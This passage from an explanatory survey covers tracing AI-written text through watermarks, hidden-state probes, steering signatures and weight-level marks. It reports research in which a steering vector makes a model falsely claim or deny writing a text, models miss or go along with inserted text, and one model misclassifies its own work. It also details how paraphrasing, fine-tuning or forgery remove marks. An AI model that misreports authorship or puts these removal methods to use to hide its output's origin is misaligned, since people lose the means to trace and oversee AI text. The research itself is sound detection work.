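Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's watermark when text is both long and predictable. Let ε be the share of tokens whose link to the key has survived editing, and let Δ be the chance that the model picks anything other than its most likely token. With a fixed number of columns and a fixed entropy budget, the length needed to detect textGrain grows roughly as

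$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 \Delta^2}$$

while the best possible detector for Aaronson's rule needs a length that grows only as $1/(\varepsilon^2\Delta)$. If the model's favourite token goes from 90% to 99%, Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. textGrain then needs about 100 times as much text and Aaronson's rule about 10 times. This fits OpenAI's weak results for mathematics, although the theorem describes how the required length grows and can't predict a detection rate at 400 tokens.

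The comparison is less damaging to textGrain in practice than it sounds, because Aaronson's rule has this advantage only with a more elaborate detector. With the simple sum, the text length it needs grows as fast as textGrain's. The loss also comes from the fixed number of columns, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a watermark that uses up the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain isn't. They also propose a better test for textGrain. Its rate of missed marks falls faster than that of OpenAI's sum as texts get longer. The test uses the same scores as the sum, so OpenAI could adopt it without changing how ChatGPT generates text.

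OpenAI said in October that it would release textGrain's code and add details to the technical report. Publishing the code would let outsiders measure the error rates on their own texts, with their own keys.

### Who can test a text?

| Company | Text marked by default | Who can use the text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Most AI-generated text, including Gemini's | Early testers from 2025, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers |
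| Anthropic | All text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations such as regulators, media and educational bodies, and selected business customers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text for EU users | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |

A reader who finds a suspicious review therefore has no detector to use. Anthropic calls its service a private preview and plans to widen access. The business customers in the table are companies that need to check the marks in their own Claude output to comply with the Act. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation.

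Both companies are much more open with other media. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata or upload an image or a recording to OpenAI's verification tool. OpenAI says it treats text differently because checks on text can miss marks or produce false positives.

ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* objects that nobody can independently confirm a result, and that writers can't see whether their own text contains a mark. Proofs like those of PVMark and VOW would address the first objection.

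### Meta, Mistral, xAI and open-weight models

Article 50(2) applies equally to Meta, Mistral and xAI when they offer a chatbot in the EU. InfoQ reports that Meta attaches C2PA metadata to synthetic media. This metadata doesn't help identify text copied from a chat.

Watermarking is harder for companies that publish their models' weights. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT run on computers that their developers or cloud partners control, so users can't skip the step that adds the mark. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with ordinary sampling code, which leaves out any watermark that works by adjusting the choice of token.

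The EU AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50, which requires AI-generated text to be marked. A company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model therefore has to mark the chatbot's text, and it can use Google's free watermarking code to do so. A private person who runs the same model at home to write fake reviews is unlikely to mark them.

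For such models, the mark would have to be built into the weights so that the text carries it whatever sampling code the user runs. Even then, Puccetti observes that individuals can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. This could weaken the mark. The study's table of chatbot makers that had published weights by October 2025 includes Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and several academic projects. Marked text from the three largest closed providers will therefore circulate alongside unmarked text from models that anyone can download.

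### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

The announcement about Claude set off a dispute over writing quality. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog *Daring Fireball*, argued that any biasing of word choice degrades writing. ArentFox Schiff calls this the basic criticism of text watermarks. On this view, a model should choose the word that best fits the meaning, tone and context, and a watermark reduces that precision to record where the text came from.

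Language models draw at random from likely words rather than always choosing the best one, and a distortion-free watermark leaves each word's chance unchanged, averaged over keys. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are as varied as before, but someone who knows the digits can tell afterwards that the moves came from them.

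The same property keeps the watermark from making unusual words more common overall. A word with a 0.1% chance may become more likely under one key but less likely under others, so across keys it still appears about once in a thousand such choices.

The best evidence for Anthropic's position is still Google's Gemini trial, which found no significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic says its internal tests also showed no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it published no figures. According to 樊, OpenAI reported no practically meaningful loss on several benchmarks for its Astra model. Benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, so they can't settle an argument about style. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing.

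Gruber's objection applies to green-list watermarks, which make the model choose less likely words more often. It is much weaker against the methods that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use. These methods could still make answers more alike, which a novelist who asks for twenty versions of a sentence would be more likely to notice than someone who asks for one. textGrain's budget addresses this problem directly, but only OpenAI knows the value it has chosen.

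### Marks on text that a person wrote

Stan (2026) objects in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the Act exempts standard editing but Claude's watermark does not. An email that a person wrote and Claude proofread may therefore carry a mark that the law doesn't require. Meanwhile, a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a visible label.

Anthropic replies that proofreading involves few word choices that could carry the watermark. This is convincing for light corrections, but less so when a user asks Claude to "improve" a draft and it rewrites half of the sentences. The result could contain enough of Claude's choices to test positive, and the Act leaves undefined whether such a rewrite still counts as standard editing.

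An exemption for editing would be difficult to build into the watermark. The system would have to decide, before writing each answer, whether the request counted as editing, and users could disguise other requests as editing to avoid the mark. OpenAI plans to watermark only eligible text in the EU by default, which narrows the problem, but the documents Rijo examined don't include the criteria for eligibility.

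## Can a model's internal states show where a text came from?

Someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave out the watermark, so tracing the resulting text requires other evidence. One source is the hidden states a model produces when it processes the finished text, which differ on average between human and machine writing.

### From hidden states to a verdict

Detectors built on hidden states mostly follow the same procedure:

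1. An investigator collects texts of known origin, some by people and some by language models.
2. A model, called the observer, processes each text. It doesn't have to be the model that wrote any of them.
3. A program records the hidden states at one or more layers and averages them over the tokens, so that a text of any length becomes a single vector.
4. From the labelled vectors, the program works out a direction that leads from human texts towards machine texts.
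5. It projects each vector onto this direction, which gives one score per text.
6. The investigator sets a threshold, ideally with human texts that played no part in finding the direction.

To classify a new text, we run it through the same observer and label it machine-written if its score passes the threshold. This kind of classifier is called a linear probe.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, averaging (1, 2) for human texts and (3, 1) for machine texts. The direction from the human average to the machine average is (2, −1), so a text's score is twice its first number minus its second. The average human text scores 0 and the average machine text scores 5. A new text at (2.5, 1.5) scores 3.5, so a threshold of 2.5 would flag it. Real vectors are much longer; those of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that several of these studies use, have 4,096 numbers. With that many numbers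 and only about a thousand training texts, some direction will perfectly separate almost any two groups, even randomly labeled ones, so only results on new texts count as evidence.

Other post hoc methods use only the model's output probabilities. The simplest measure is perplexity, $\exp(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token *t*. A text in which every token has a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. Models mostly write tokens to which they give high probabilities, so machine text should have lower perplexity than human text. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a more elaborate method called ATLAS. It adapts one open model into five versions, each of which predicts text from one model family (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama) especially well. ATLAS attributes a text to the family whose version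 gives its tokens the highest probabilities, with a limit on how much any single token can count. A model computes its probabilities from its last layer's hidden states, so the hidden states contain at least as much information. But a probe needs labelled examples to find which of that information relates to origin, while perplexity needs no training.

### RepreGuard

*RepreGuard* reads hidden states from an observer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trains on 512 pairs of human and machine texts. At each layer, it subtracts the human text's hidden states from the machine text's, then applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most. To score a new text, it projects each token's hidden state at each layer onto that layer's direction, then averages the results over layers and tokens.

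Human texts mostly scored between −2 and 2, and machine texts between 0 and 8. The hidden states were similar for roughly the first 20 tokens and then diverged, mainly from layer 11 of 32 onwards. This fits the fact that later tokens' vectors depend on more of the preceding text.

The test texts were academic abstracts, news, stories and Yelp reviews. The machine-written versions came from four models from 2023: ChatGPT, Claude Instant, Google's PaLM and Llama-2-70B. *RepreGuard* reports an average AUROC of 0.963 when the detector was trained and tested on text from the same model, and 0.935 when it was tested on text from a different one. When it was trained on three kinds of writing and tested on the fourth, the average was 0.916.

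These figures are probably not true AUROCs. An AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a method that learns only a threshold should get the same value whatever texts it is trained on. Yet the reported values for Binoculars, one such method in the comparison, range from 0.924 to 0.986 on ChatGPT text, depending on the training set. The researchers probably calculated the figures from yes-or-no verdicts, which gives the average of the share of machine texts flagged and the share of human texts not flagged.

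A later rerun on the same benchmark supports this reading. For a detector trained on ChatGPT and tested on Claude Instant, *RepreGuard* reports 0.850, while *Steer-to-Detect* reports an AUROC of 0.983 for the same method. The method still ranked the texts well, but the threshold learned from ChatGPT was wrong for Claude. The lower figure is more useful to someone who sets a threshold once and later has to judge text from an unfamiliar model.

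On the same measure, *RepreGuard* scored 0.84 on 64-token texts and 0.93 on 256-token texts. The choice of observer model mattered more than text length. Phi-2 and GPT-Neo both have 2.7 billion parameters, but Phi-2 did almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-Neo did no better than guessing.

### Steering the observer

*Steer-to-Detect* changes the observer's hidden states to separate human and machine texts further before scoring them. With Llama-3.1-8B as the observer, it goes through these steps:

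1. It adds the same vector *v* to the hidden state of every token at layer 11. The remaining layers then process the altered states as usual.
2. It averages the hidden states over the last eight layers and the last quarter of the tokens, and scales the result to length 1.
3. It projects this vector onto the difference between the typical machine direction $\mu_1$ and the typical human direction $\mu_0$.

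If $f_v(x)$ is the scaled vector for text *x*, the score is

$$S(x) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top f_v(x)$$

Training adjusts *v* in small steps to move the two groups apart, without changing the observer's weights. As with *RepreGuard*, 512 pairs are enough. Processing a text took 0.3 seconds on one graphics card.

The threshold comes from a separate set of *n* human texts. *Steer-to-Detect* proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the true false positive rate differs from the target by at most

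$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

With 1,000 texts and δ = 0.05, this margin is 4.4 percentage points, so a target of 1% guarantees only that the true rate is below about 5.4%. The error is usually about 0.3 points, and in one test with a 1% target, the measured rates were between 0.8% and 1.3%. The guarantee also requires that later human texts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so it would not cover poems if the threshold was set on product reviews.

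The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, all of which *Steer-to-Detect* measured. The first three rows use models from 2023, and the rest use newer models.

| Trained on text from | Tested on text from | RepreGuard | Steer-to-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Claude Instant | 79% | 83% |
| PaLM | Claude Instant | 77% | 95% |
| Claude Instant | PaLM | 70% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B | 57% | 93% |
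| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | 17% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | 12% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 21% | 81% |

Steer-to-Detect transferred well between most of these models, but GPT-5.4 was harder to detect. Training on GPT-5.4's own text raised the detection rate only to 81%, so the change of model explains only part of the difficulty. RoBERTa, an older language model fine-tuned as a classifier on the same Gemini examples, detected 36% of the GPT-5.4 texts. The test on newer models had only 302 documents, so its 1% false positive rate depends on at most three human texts.

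Detection also weakened on other collections of text. After training on the benchmark with the older models' texts, Steer-to-Detect detected 61% of machine texts from three other benchmarks at 256 tokens, 79% at 512 and 96% at 1,024. A much larger test used 21,686 human and 20,000 machine texts from those benchmarks. With false positives limited to 1 in 10,000, Steer-to-Detect caught 38.5% of the machine texts and RepreGuard 14%, far below the near-perfect results on familiar text.

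Rewriting can remove much of the evidence too. At a 1% false positive rate, polishing the older models' text cut Steer-to-Detect's detection rate from 97% to 24%. Translating the text into another language and back cut the rate from 97% to 67%, and paraphrasing with Dipper cut it to 85%.

Most of the information seems to be available without steering. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, on the same observer's unaltered hidden states. These classifiers detected 77 to 79% of fully AI-revised text from unseen models, compared with 81% for Steer-to-Detect. When AI had revised only about half of the sentences, they detected 33 to 37%, compared with 38% for Steer-to-Detect.

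It is harder to tell which features of the text the hidden states reflect. When the researchers added the vector *v*, some words' logits changed differently for machine and human text. The words with the largest differences included "subsequently", "aforementioned" and "plethora". Formal style is therefore probably part of the signal, but people can write formally too. The vector itself didn't correspond to any recognisable set of words.

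### One model and its own summaries

RepreGuard and Steer-to-Detect separate machine text from human text, whichever model wrote it. *LLM Self-Recognition* first tests whether a model's hidden states distinguish the model's own writing from a person's. This experiment uses unaltered output, though the study also uses steering to plant signatures.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder took 8,192 short BBC news articles with their published summaries. They prompted four small models to summarize the same articles in a neutral journalistic tone, at a given length and in one sentence if possible. Such short summaries leave little room for individual style. The researchers then ran each model on its own summaries and the BBC's, averaged the hidden states at one layer, and trained a linear probe on 80% of the data.

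They tested the probe on the other 20%, once with the original prompt and article in front of the summary and once with the summary alone. For comparison, they ranked the summaries by perplexity. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Probe, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Probe, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.323 |
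| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9999 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9996 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

Without the prompt, the probe lost almost no accuracy, but perplexity became useless for the Llama models. Perplexity probably failed because a model can predict its own summary well only when it has the article. Without the article, the names and events are hard to predict no matter who wrote the summary, and a text of about 30 tokens contains little else. For Ministral, the BBC's summaries usually had lower perplexity than the model's own, perhaps because some of the BBC's were in its training data.

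The researchers looked for simpler explanations. When they trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on one subject, such as business, it worked almost as well on the others. Nearly every layer gave similar results. When they lowercased all summaries, removed punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Length could still have helped with Ministral, whose summaries averaged 44 tokens, compared with 26 for the BBC's. If both sets of lengths were normally distributed, length alone would give an AUROC of about 0.91.

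### Did the probe identify the model?

The probe can separate a model's summaries from the BBC's, but that doesn't show that it can identify that particular model. All the machine summaries in its training data came from one model, so a probe that had learned only the general features of chatbot writing could have scored just as well.

A further test in *LLM Self-Recognition* supports this explanation. The researchers kept each probe and its observer fixed but replaced the machine summaries with ones from another model, Ministral. The Llama-3.1-8B probe was 98.0% accurate with its own model's summaries and 98.7% accurate with Ministral's. The probes for the two smaller Llama models also did slightly better with Ministral's summaries. A probe that detected only its own model's text would have rejected them.

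The Ministral probe was more selective, with 99.9% accuracy on its own model's summaries but 77 to 81% on those from the Llama models. If half of the test texts were human and the probe classified nearly all of those correctly, it still classed 54 to 62% of the Llama summaries with Ministral's own. The study presents the drop in accuracy as evidence that the traces are partly specific to a model. Ministral's longer summaries could also explain the drop, since a probe that relied on length would misclassify some shorter Llama summaries as the BBC's.

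To test recognition properly, the researchers would have to train the probe to separate one model's text from text that several other models wrote from the same prompts. Ko and colleagues ran a similar test with ATLAS, which uses output probabilities. They gave the same prompts to all five model families and collected texts of 90 to 220 words. They trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions in each family, then tested it after changing the subject and prompt, the model version, or both. The table shows the share of texts that ATLAS attributed to the right family. Guessing would give 20%.

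| Change since training | ATLAS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New subjects and prompts | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Newer model versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both | 74.3% | 65.3% |

These results are better evidence than the BBC experiment that a text can reveal its model family, but attribution can be much less reliable for a newer version of a model. ATLAS also assigns every text to one of its five families, so it would misattribute a text from a sixth company's model.

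Attribution can also go wrong when one model has learned from another. Ko and colleagues used ATLAS on student models trained on the output of a larger teacher model, and it identified the right teacher every time. This could help a company show that a competitor copied its model, but for the same reason, an investigator could attribute a student's text to its teacher.

### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

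A chatbot normally can't search other users' conversations, so if someone pastes in a text and asks whether the chatbot wrote it, the chatbot has to work out the answer from the text. Even the more general question of whether a person or a machine wrote a text is hard for a model to answer directly. *RepreGuard* put that question to a language model, which scored 0.54 on average, where guessing gives 0.50.

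Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested the narrower question of whether a model can recognize its own text. They showed the chat version of Llama 3 8B one text at a time, with the instructions its author had followed, and asked the model whether it had written the text. They counted a success when the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the matching human one. The table compares the model's answers with a simple rule that picks the text with the lower perplexity.

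| Type of text | Model's answers | Lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 57% | 80% |
| BBC summaries | 61% | 54% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52% | 64% |
| Continuations of existing documents | 66% | 99% |

The 52% result was not significantly different from guessing. The base model, which had no chat training, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Ackerman and Panickssery concluded that the chat model had learned its own style during chat training. They also found that its answers were almost unrelated to perplexity, even though using perplexity would usually have given better results.

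The model had more trouble telling its own text from other models'. In another test, it had to choose which of two texts it had written. It could often tell its text from GPT-4's or Claude's, but its own texts were frequently longer. After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, it mostly couldn't, although it could still tell its own text from a person's. As with the BBC summaries, this could mean that the model recognises chatbot writing in general.

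#### A direction that controls the answer

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the source of these answers in the model's residual stream, the vector that each layer adds to and passes on. They selected 290 pairs of texts for which the model had answered correctly about both its own text and the human one. For each pair, they took the difference between the model's hidden states for the two texts just before the answer. They averaged these differences and then removed components related to particular answer words, such as "Yes" or "A".

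Adding the resulting vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim to have written every text in a test, regardless of author. Subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. In one example, the unaltered model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but claimed to have written it when the vector was added. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the text under examination could also change the answer.

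Removing this direction from the hidden states reduced the share of texts the model labeled as its own from about 50% to less than 30%, both for human texts and for texts it had written. The direction therefore strongly affects how the model labels a text, but this is weak evidence that the direction represents who wrote the text. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, and unpleasant or technical ones activated it least. It may measure how closely a text resembles the answers that chat training rewards.

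#### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition by measuring the entropy of a model's next-token distribution as the model processed existing text, without asking it anything. Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all five sets of answers.

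Each of the five models had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. This rules out the explanation that one model's answers were the most predictable, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on those answers. The BBC experiment did not include this comparison with other models.

The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. Chat training was also necessary. The base version of OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, showed no effect. After the model was trained on example conversations, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. After further training on human preferences, it also appeared in the user's part and in text without a chat format.

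The effect may come from surprise rather than recognition. A model's hidden states contain a measure of how unexpected the latest token was, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that changing this measure also changes the entropy of the next prediction. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens it gave a high probability, so few of them are surprising and the entropy can stay low without any information about authorship. The researchers think surprise explains at least part of the effect.

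Low entropy alone would be an unreliable test of origin, because a model also has low entropy on text it has memorised, such as a famous speech. The study reports averages over answers to 20 prompts, which don't show how often a single text would be misclassified.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models can report when someone else has written part of their answer. These explicit reports depend on a different mechanism from the entropy effect, and the model uses it only immediately before reporting.

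#### Text inserted into a model's own turn

Developers and safety researchers often write the beginning of a model's answer and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this. They started with 1,527 questions about harmless choices, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven ways and kept only those to which a model always gave the same answer.

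They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options, either as part of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 words or so of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its previous text had come from someone else and recorded whether it returned to its usual preference.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its preference, depending on the type of insertion. It never denied producing its text in a conversation that the researchers had left alone. When the question was worded most helpfully, its reasoning identified 95% of the insertions, so the lower rates underestimate what the model can do.

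Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the researchers had written the start of the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged the insertion but still went along with it in 28% of cases. In 12%, it returned to its own preference without reporting anything wrong. In further tests, an unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to flag the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly made them more likely to resist it. A model that suddenly reverses its position may therefore be reacting to the opinion without recognising that someone else wrote the text.

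Results were less consistent on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues gave models records of earlier work on programming problems and asked whether the work was their own. Claude Opus 4.5 separated its own work from other models' fairly well, but it was close to guessing on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 did better on the chats than on the programming records.

Some models relied on clues that had little to do with writing. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify programming work as their own if it had succeeded. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 classified almost all the programming work it was shown as not its own, including most of its own successful solutions.

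## Can an origin signal be written into the internal states, or recorded from them?

A developer who controls the model can prepare evidence of a text's origin while the model writes, which is better than relying on accidental traces in the hidden states. The developer can alter the hidden states so that the text carries a signal, or leave the text unchanged and store a compact record of the states. The developer can also train a preference for certain words into the model's weights.

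To check a text with these methods, someone usually feeds it back through a model, much as a post hoc detector does. However, each method works only if someone prepared for the check before or during generation, so none of them is post hoc tracing.

### Steering signatures

The method in *LLM Self-Recognition* gives each copy of a model its own vector. At every step of generation, the system adds this vector to the hidden state at one layer near the middle of the model:

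$$A_l(x_i) \leftarrow A_l(x_i) + \alpha v$$

Here $A_l(x_i)$ is the hidden state at layer *l* for token $x_i$, *v* is the vector and α is the strength. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder drew the entries of *v* at random between −1 and 1 and set 99.7% of them to zero, so in Llama-3.1-8B only about 12 of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers change. With α = 5, each shifts by at most 5. The later layers turn the altered states into slightly different logits, so the model picks somewhat different words.

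The finished text contains only those words, so the detector looks for the vector's influence by running the text through the same model without steering and recording the hidden states at the same layer. On average, these states still point slightly in the direction of *v*.

In the main test, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B with different vectors answered 1,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each, and two detectors had to identify which copy wrote each text. Both copies are the same model, so recognising chatbot writing in general would not help, and random guessing would be 50% accurate. One detector compares each token's hidden state with the two vectors by cosine similarity and takes a majority vote over the tokens. The other replaces the comparison with a small neural network trained on labelled examples. The paraphrases came from Dipper.

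| Detector | Single tokens | Whole text | Whole text after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 62.9% | 84.6% | 77.8% |
| Trained classifier | 90.5% | 99.1% | 89.3% |

The cosine result is the clearer evidence that the vector itself leaves a trace, because that detector was not trained on examples. Detection is close to chance for the first few tokens of a text, and the signal grows as the hidden states incorporate more of the preceding words.

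Like ATLAS, the detector always picks one of its candidates, so it would assign even a newspaper article to one of the two copies. Attribution became harder as the number of copies approached 20. The researchers suggest combining several vectors, so that the presence or absence of each one encodes a bit, but they haven't tested this.

Recovering the signal depends on having the right model. When Ministral-3-8B wrote the steered texts and the detector used Llama-3.1-8B, the text-level F1 scores were between 0.51 and 0.65, where guessing gives about 0.5. This is expected because the 500th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th in another's. Between the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.80 to 0.94. Even with the same model, a classifier trained on answers to questions scored only 0.84 on news text, compared with 0.99 on new answers.

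The loss of quality also varies by model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, steering lowered the Llama models' scores by at most 2%, but Ministral-3-8B's score fell from 74.2% to 70.1%. All the models used the same vector and strength, and tuning these for each model might reduce the loss.

Anyone who recovers the vector and the layer can forge the signature. The researchers suggest changing the vector during generation on a secret schedule, which would make it harder to recover. Detection also takes about 21% as long as generating the text, which is much longer than counting green tokens takes.

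### What does steering leave in the text?

In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tested whether steered text carries a specific, recoverable signal or is just a little odd. He steered two models of 1 to 2 billion parameters towards formality, positive sentiment or complexity, and along a random direction for comparison. He then used a program to paraphrase each sentence and tested whether a probe could separate steered from unsteered text.

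The random direction was at least as easy to detect as most of the meaningful ones. On Llama-3.2-1B at medium strength, the probe detected it with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.70 for formality. The probe also worked about equally well at every layer, and the steered layer was never the best. Pletenev concludes that steering moves the whole text away from the model's usual output and that the probe detects this general shift.

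Detection was strong mainly when the text was degraded. The random direction that scored 0.86 nearly doubled the perplexity. Among settings that kept perplexity within 15% of the original on this model, the best AUROC was 0.65. Text could also be degraded when perplexity was close to normal. With strong formality steering, Qwen3-1.7B reached an AUROC of 0.98 with perplexity only 15% above normal, but one answer in ten got stuck in a repetitive loop.

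These results are a reason for caution about small models, but they don't refute the two-copy experiment. Odd text can distinguish two steered copies only if each vector makes the text odd in its own way, which would also be a signature. Steering signatures were also weakest in the smallest model in *LLM Self-Recognition*, where attribution on the same kind of questions fell to 85%.

*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) steers sentence structure instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a long list. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Harel-Canada and Sahai used 46,579 pairs of sentences with the same meaning but one difference in construction, such as active or passive voice, to find the directions that represent each construction. A secret key selects some of these directions, and steering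 along them makes the model use certain constructions more often.

On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the detector found the mark in every text from 100 test prompts, at a false positive rate of about 2.3%. It still found every mark after a program swapped synonyms, deleted words or reordered sentences, because those edits leave most of the grammar unchanged. A paraphrase that rebuilds the sentences can remove the mark. The threshold came from the model's own unmarked text, so the false positive rate could be higher on text by a person who often uses the passive voice.

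### Choosing among finished sentences

The method of Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SAEMark*, plants a mark without changing the writing model's hidden states, logits or weights. It goes through these steps for each sentence:

1. The model writes up to 50 versions of the sentence.
2. A separate, smaller model reads each version, and a sparse autoencoder lists the features active in its hidden states.
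3. A program calculates how much of the total activity belongs to features that are the strongest for at least one token.
4. The system keeps the version whose share is closest to a target value computed from the key.

The detector recalculates the shares and compares them with the key's targets. SAEMark uses hidden states only to measure sentences, so a customer can use it with a closed model through its API. However, the model has to write many sentences that are then discarded.

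At a false positive rate of 1%, SAEMark detected 99.8% of marked English texts but only 50.2% of marked Python programs. With ten candidates per sentence instead of 50, it detected 96.8% of the English texts. Harel-Canada and Sahai got much worse results when they compared it with their own method. In their tests, SAEMark detected 99% of texts from the smaller Gemma 2 model but 13% from the larger one, and between 2% and 27% after edits to individual words. SAEMark's developers had reported that it resisted such edits well, so its robustness is unsettled.

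### A mark in the weights

Someone who runs a model themselves can leave out a green list, steering or sentence selection, but they can't leave out a mark built into the weights. GaussMark adds random noise to some of the weights and tests whether a text fits that noise. *MarkTune* (2025) trains the model further to make GaussMark's signal easier to detect. *OpenStamp* puts its mark in the matrix that turns the last hidden states into logits, but its detector doesn't yet have statistical guarantees.

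Watermarking of Experts, which te Lintelo, Wu and Picek describe in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), confines the mark to a tiny part of the model. It requires a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The method works as follows:

1. A secret seed determines a fixed green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. It also picks three experts in the second half of the model, each in a different layer.
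2. The developer trains only these experts. When the router selects one of them, the model should give the next token the probabilities that a green-list watermark would produce. Everywhere else, it should behave as before.
3. To test a text, the developer runs it through the marked model and notes where the router selects the secret experts.
4. The developer counts the green tokens that follow those positions and compares the count with what the unmarked model would have produced.

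If *H* is the number of green tokens at those positions, and $\mu_t$ is the total probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at position *t*, the score is

$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}$$

In the two models the researchers studied most closely, the router selected a secret expert for about 35% of tokens, or about 105 positions in a 300-token text. If $\mu_t$ is 0.25 at each of them, the unmarked model would produce about 26 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A count of 50 would give a score of about 5.4. Using $\mu_t$ instead of a fixed 25% keeps a predictable green token from counting as evidence.

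Across eight models, the test detected 92.5% of marked 300-token texts on average, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. It detected only about half of marked 100-token texts in the two models tested at that length. The mark raised perplexity by 14% and lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average.

A thief who doesn't know the seed can't simply remove the three experts, because in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B they are hidden among 1,020 candidates. In two other models, disabling every candidate erased the mark, but it also lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points and more than doubled the perplexity. Three methods of searching the weights for the altered experts failed to identify them. The table shows how many texts the developer could still detect after less drastic changes.

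| What the thief does | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model unchanged | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Compresses the weights to 4 bits | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Trains the model for 1,000 more steps | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Trains a different model on its text | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Paraphrases each text | 34.9% | 57.0% |

The fourth row is unusual because the new model contains no experts. It learned the preference for green words from the text alone. Paraphrasing damages this watermark as much as it does many others, since it changes both the words and each token's route through the model.

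A threshold based only on the unmarked OLMoE model's own text wrongly flagged 4.7% of human texts instead of the intended 1%. te Lintelo and colleagues therefore also calibrated it on text from humans, another model family and a fine-tuned relative of the same model. This brought the average false positive rate for each kind of text close to 1%. However, up to 5.5% of unmarked texts still exceeded the threshold when a model always picked its most likely token.

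A developer could use the same method for a model it publishes deliberately, because the tests already assume the attacker has the marked weights. The developer would have to keep the unmarked version private, because someone with both versions could compare them and find the altered experts.

### Storing a record of the hidden states

A company that rents out an open-weight model might secretly serve a cheaper version or add instructions of its own to the prompt. Customers can check for this if the company sends a record of the model's hidden states along with each answer. In the scheme of Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, nothing is planted in the text. The provider creates the record as follows:

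1. For every 32 new tokens, it finds the 128 largest values in the last layer's hidden states, along with their positions.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each.
3. It stores the coefficients and one further 2-byte number needed to read them, for a total of 258 bytes. The full hidden states for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 262,000 bytes.

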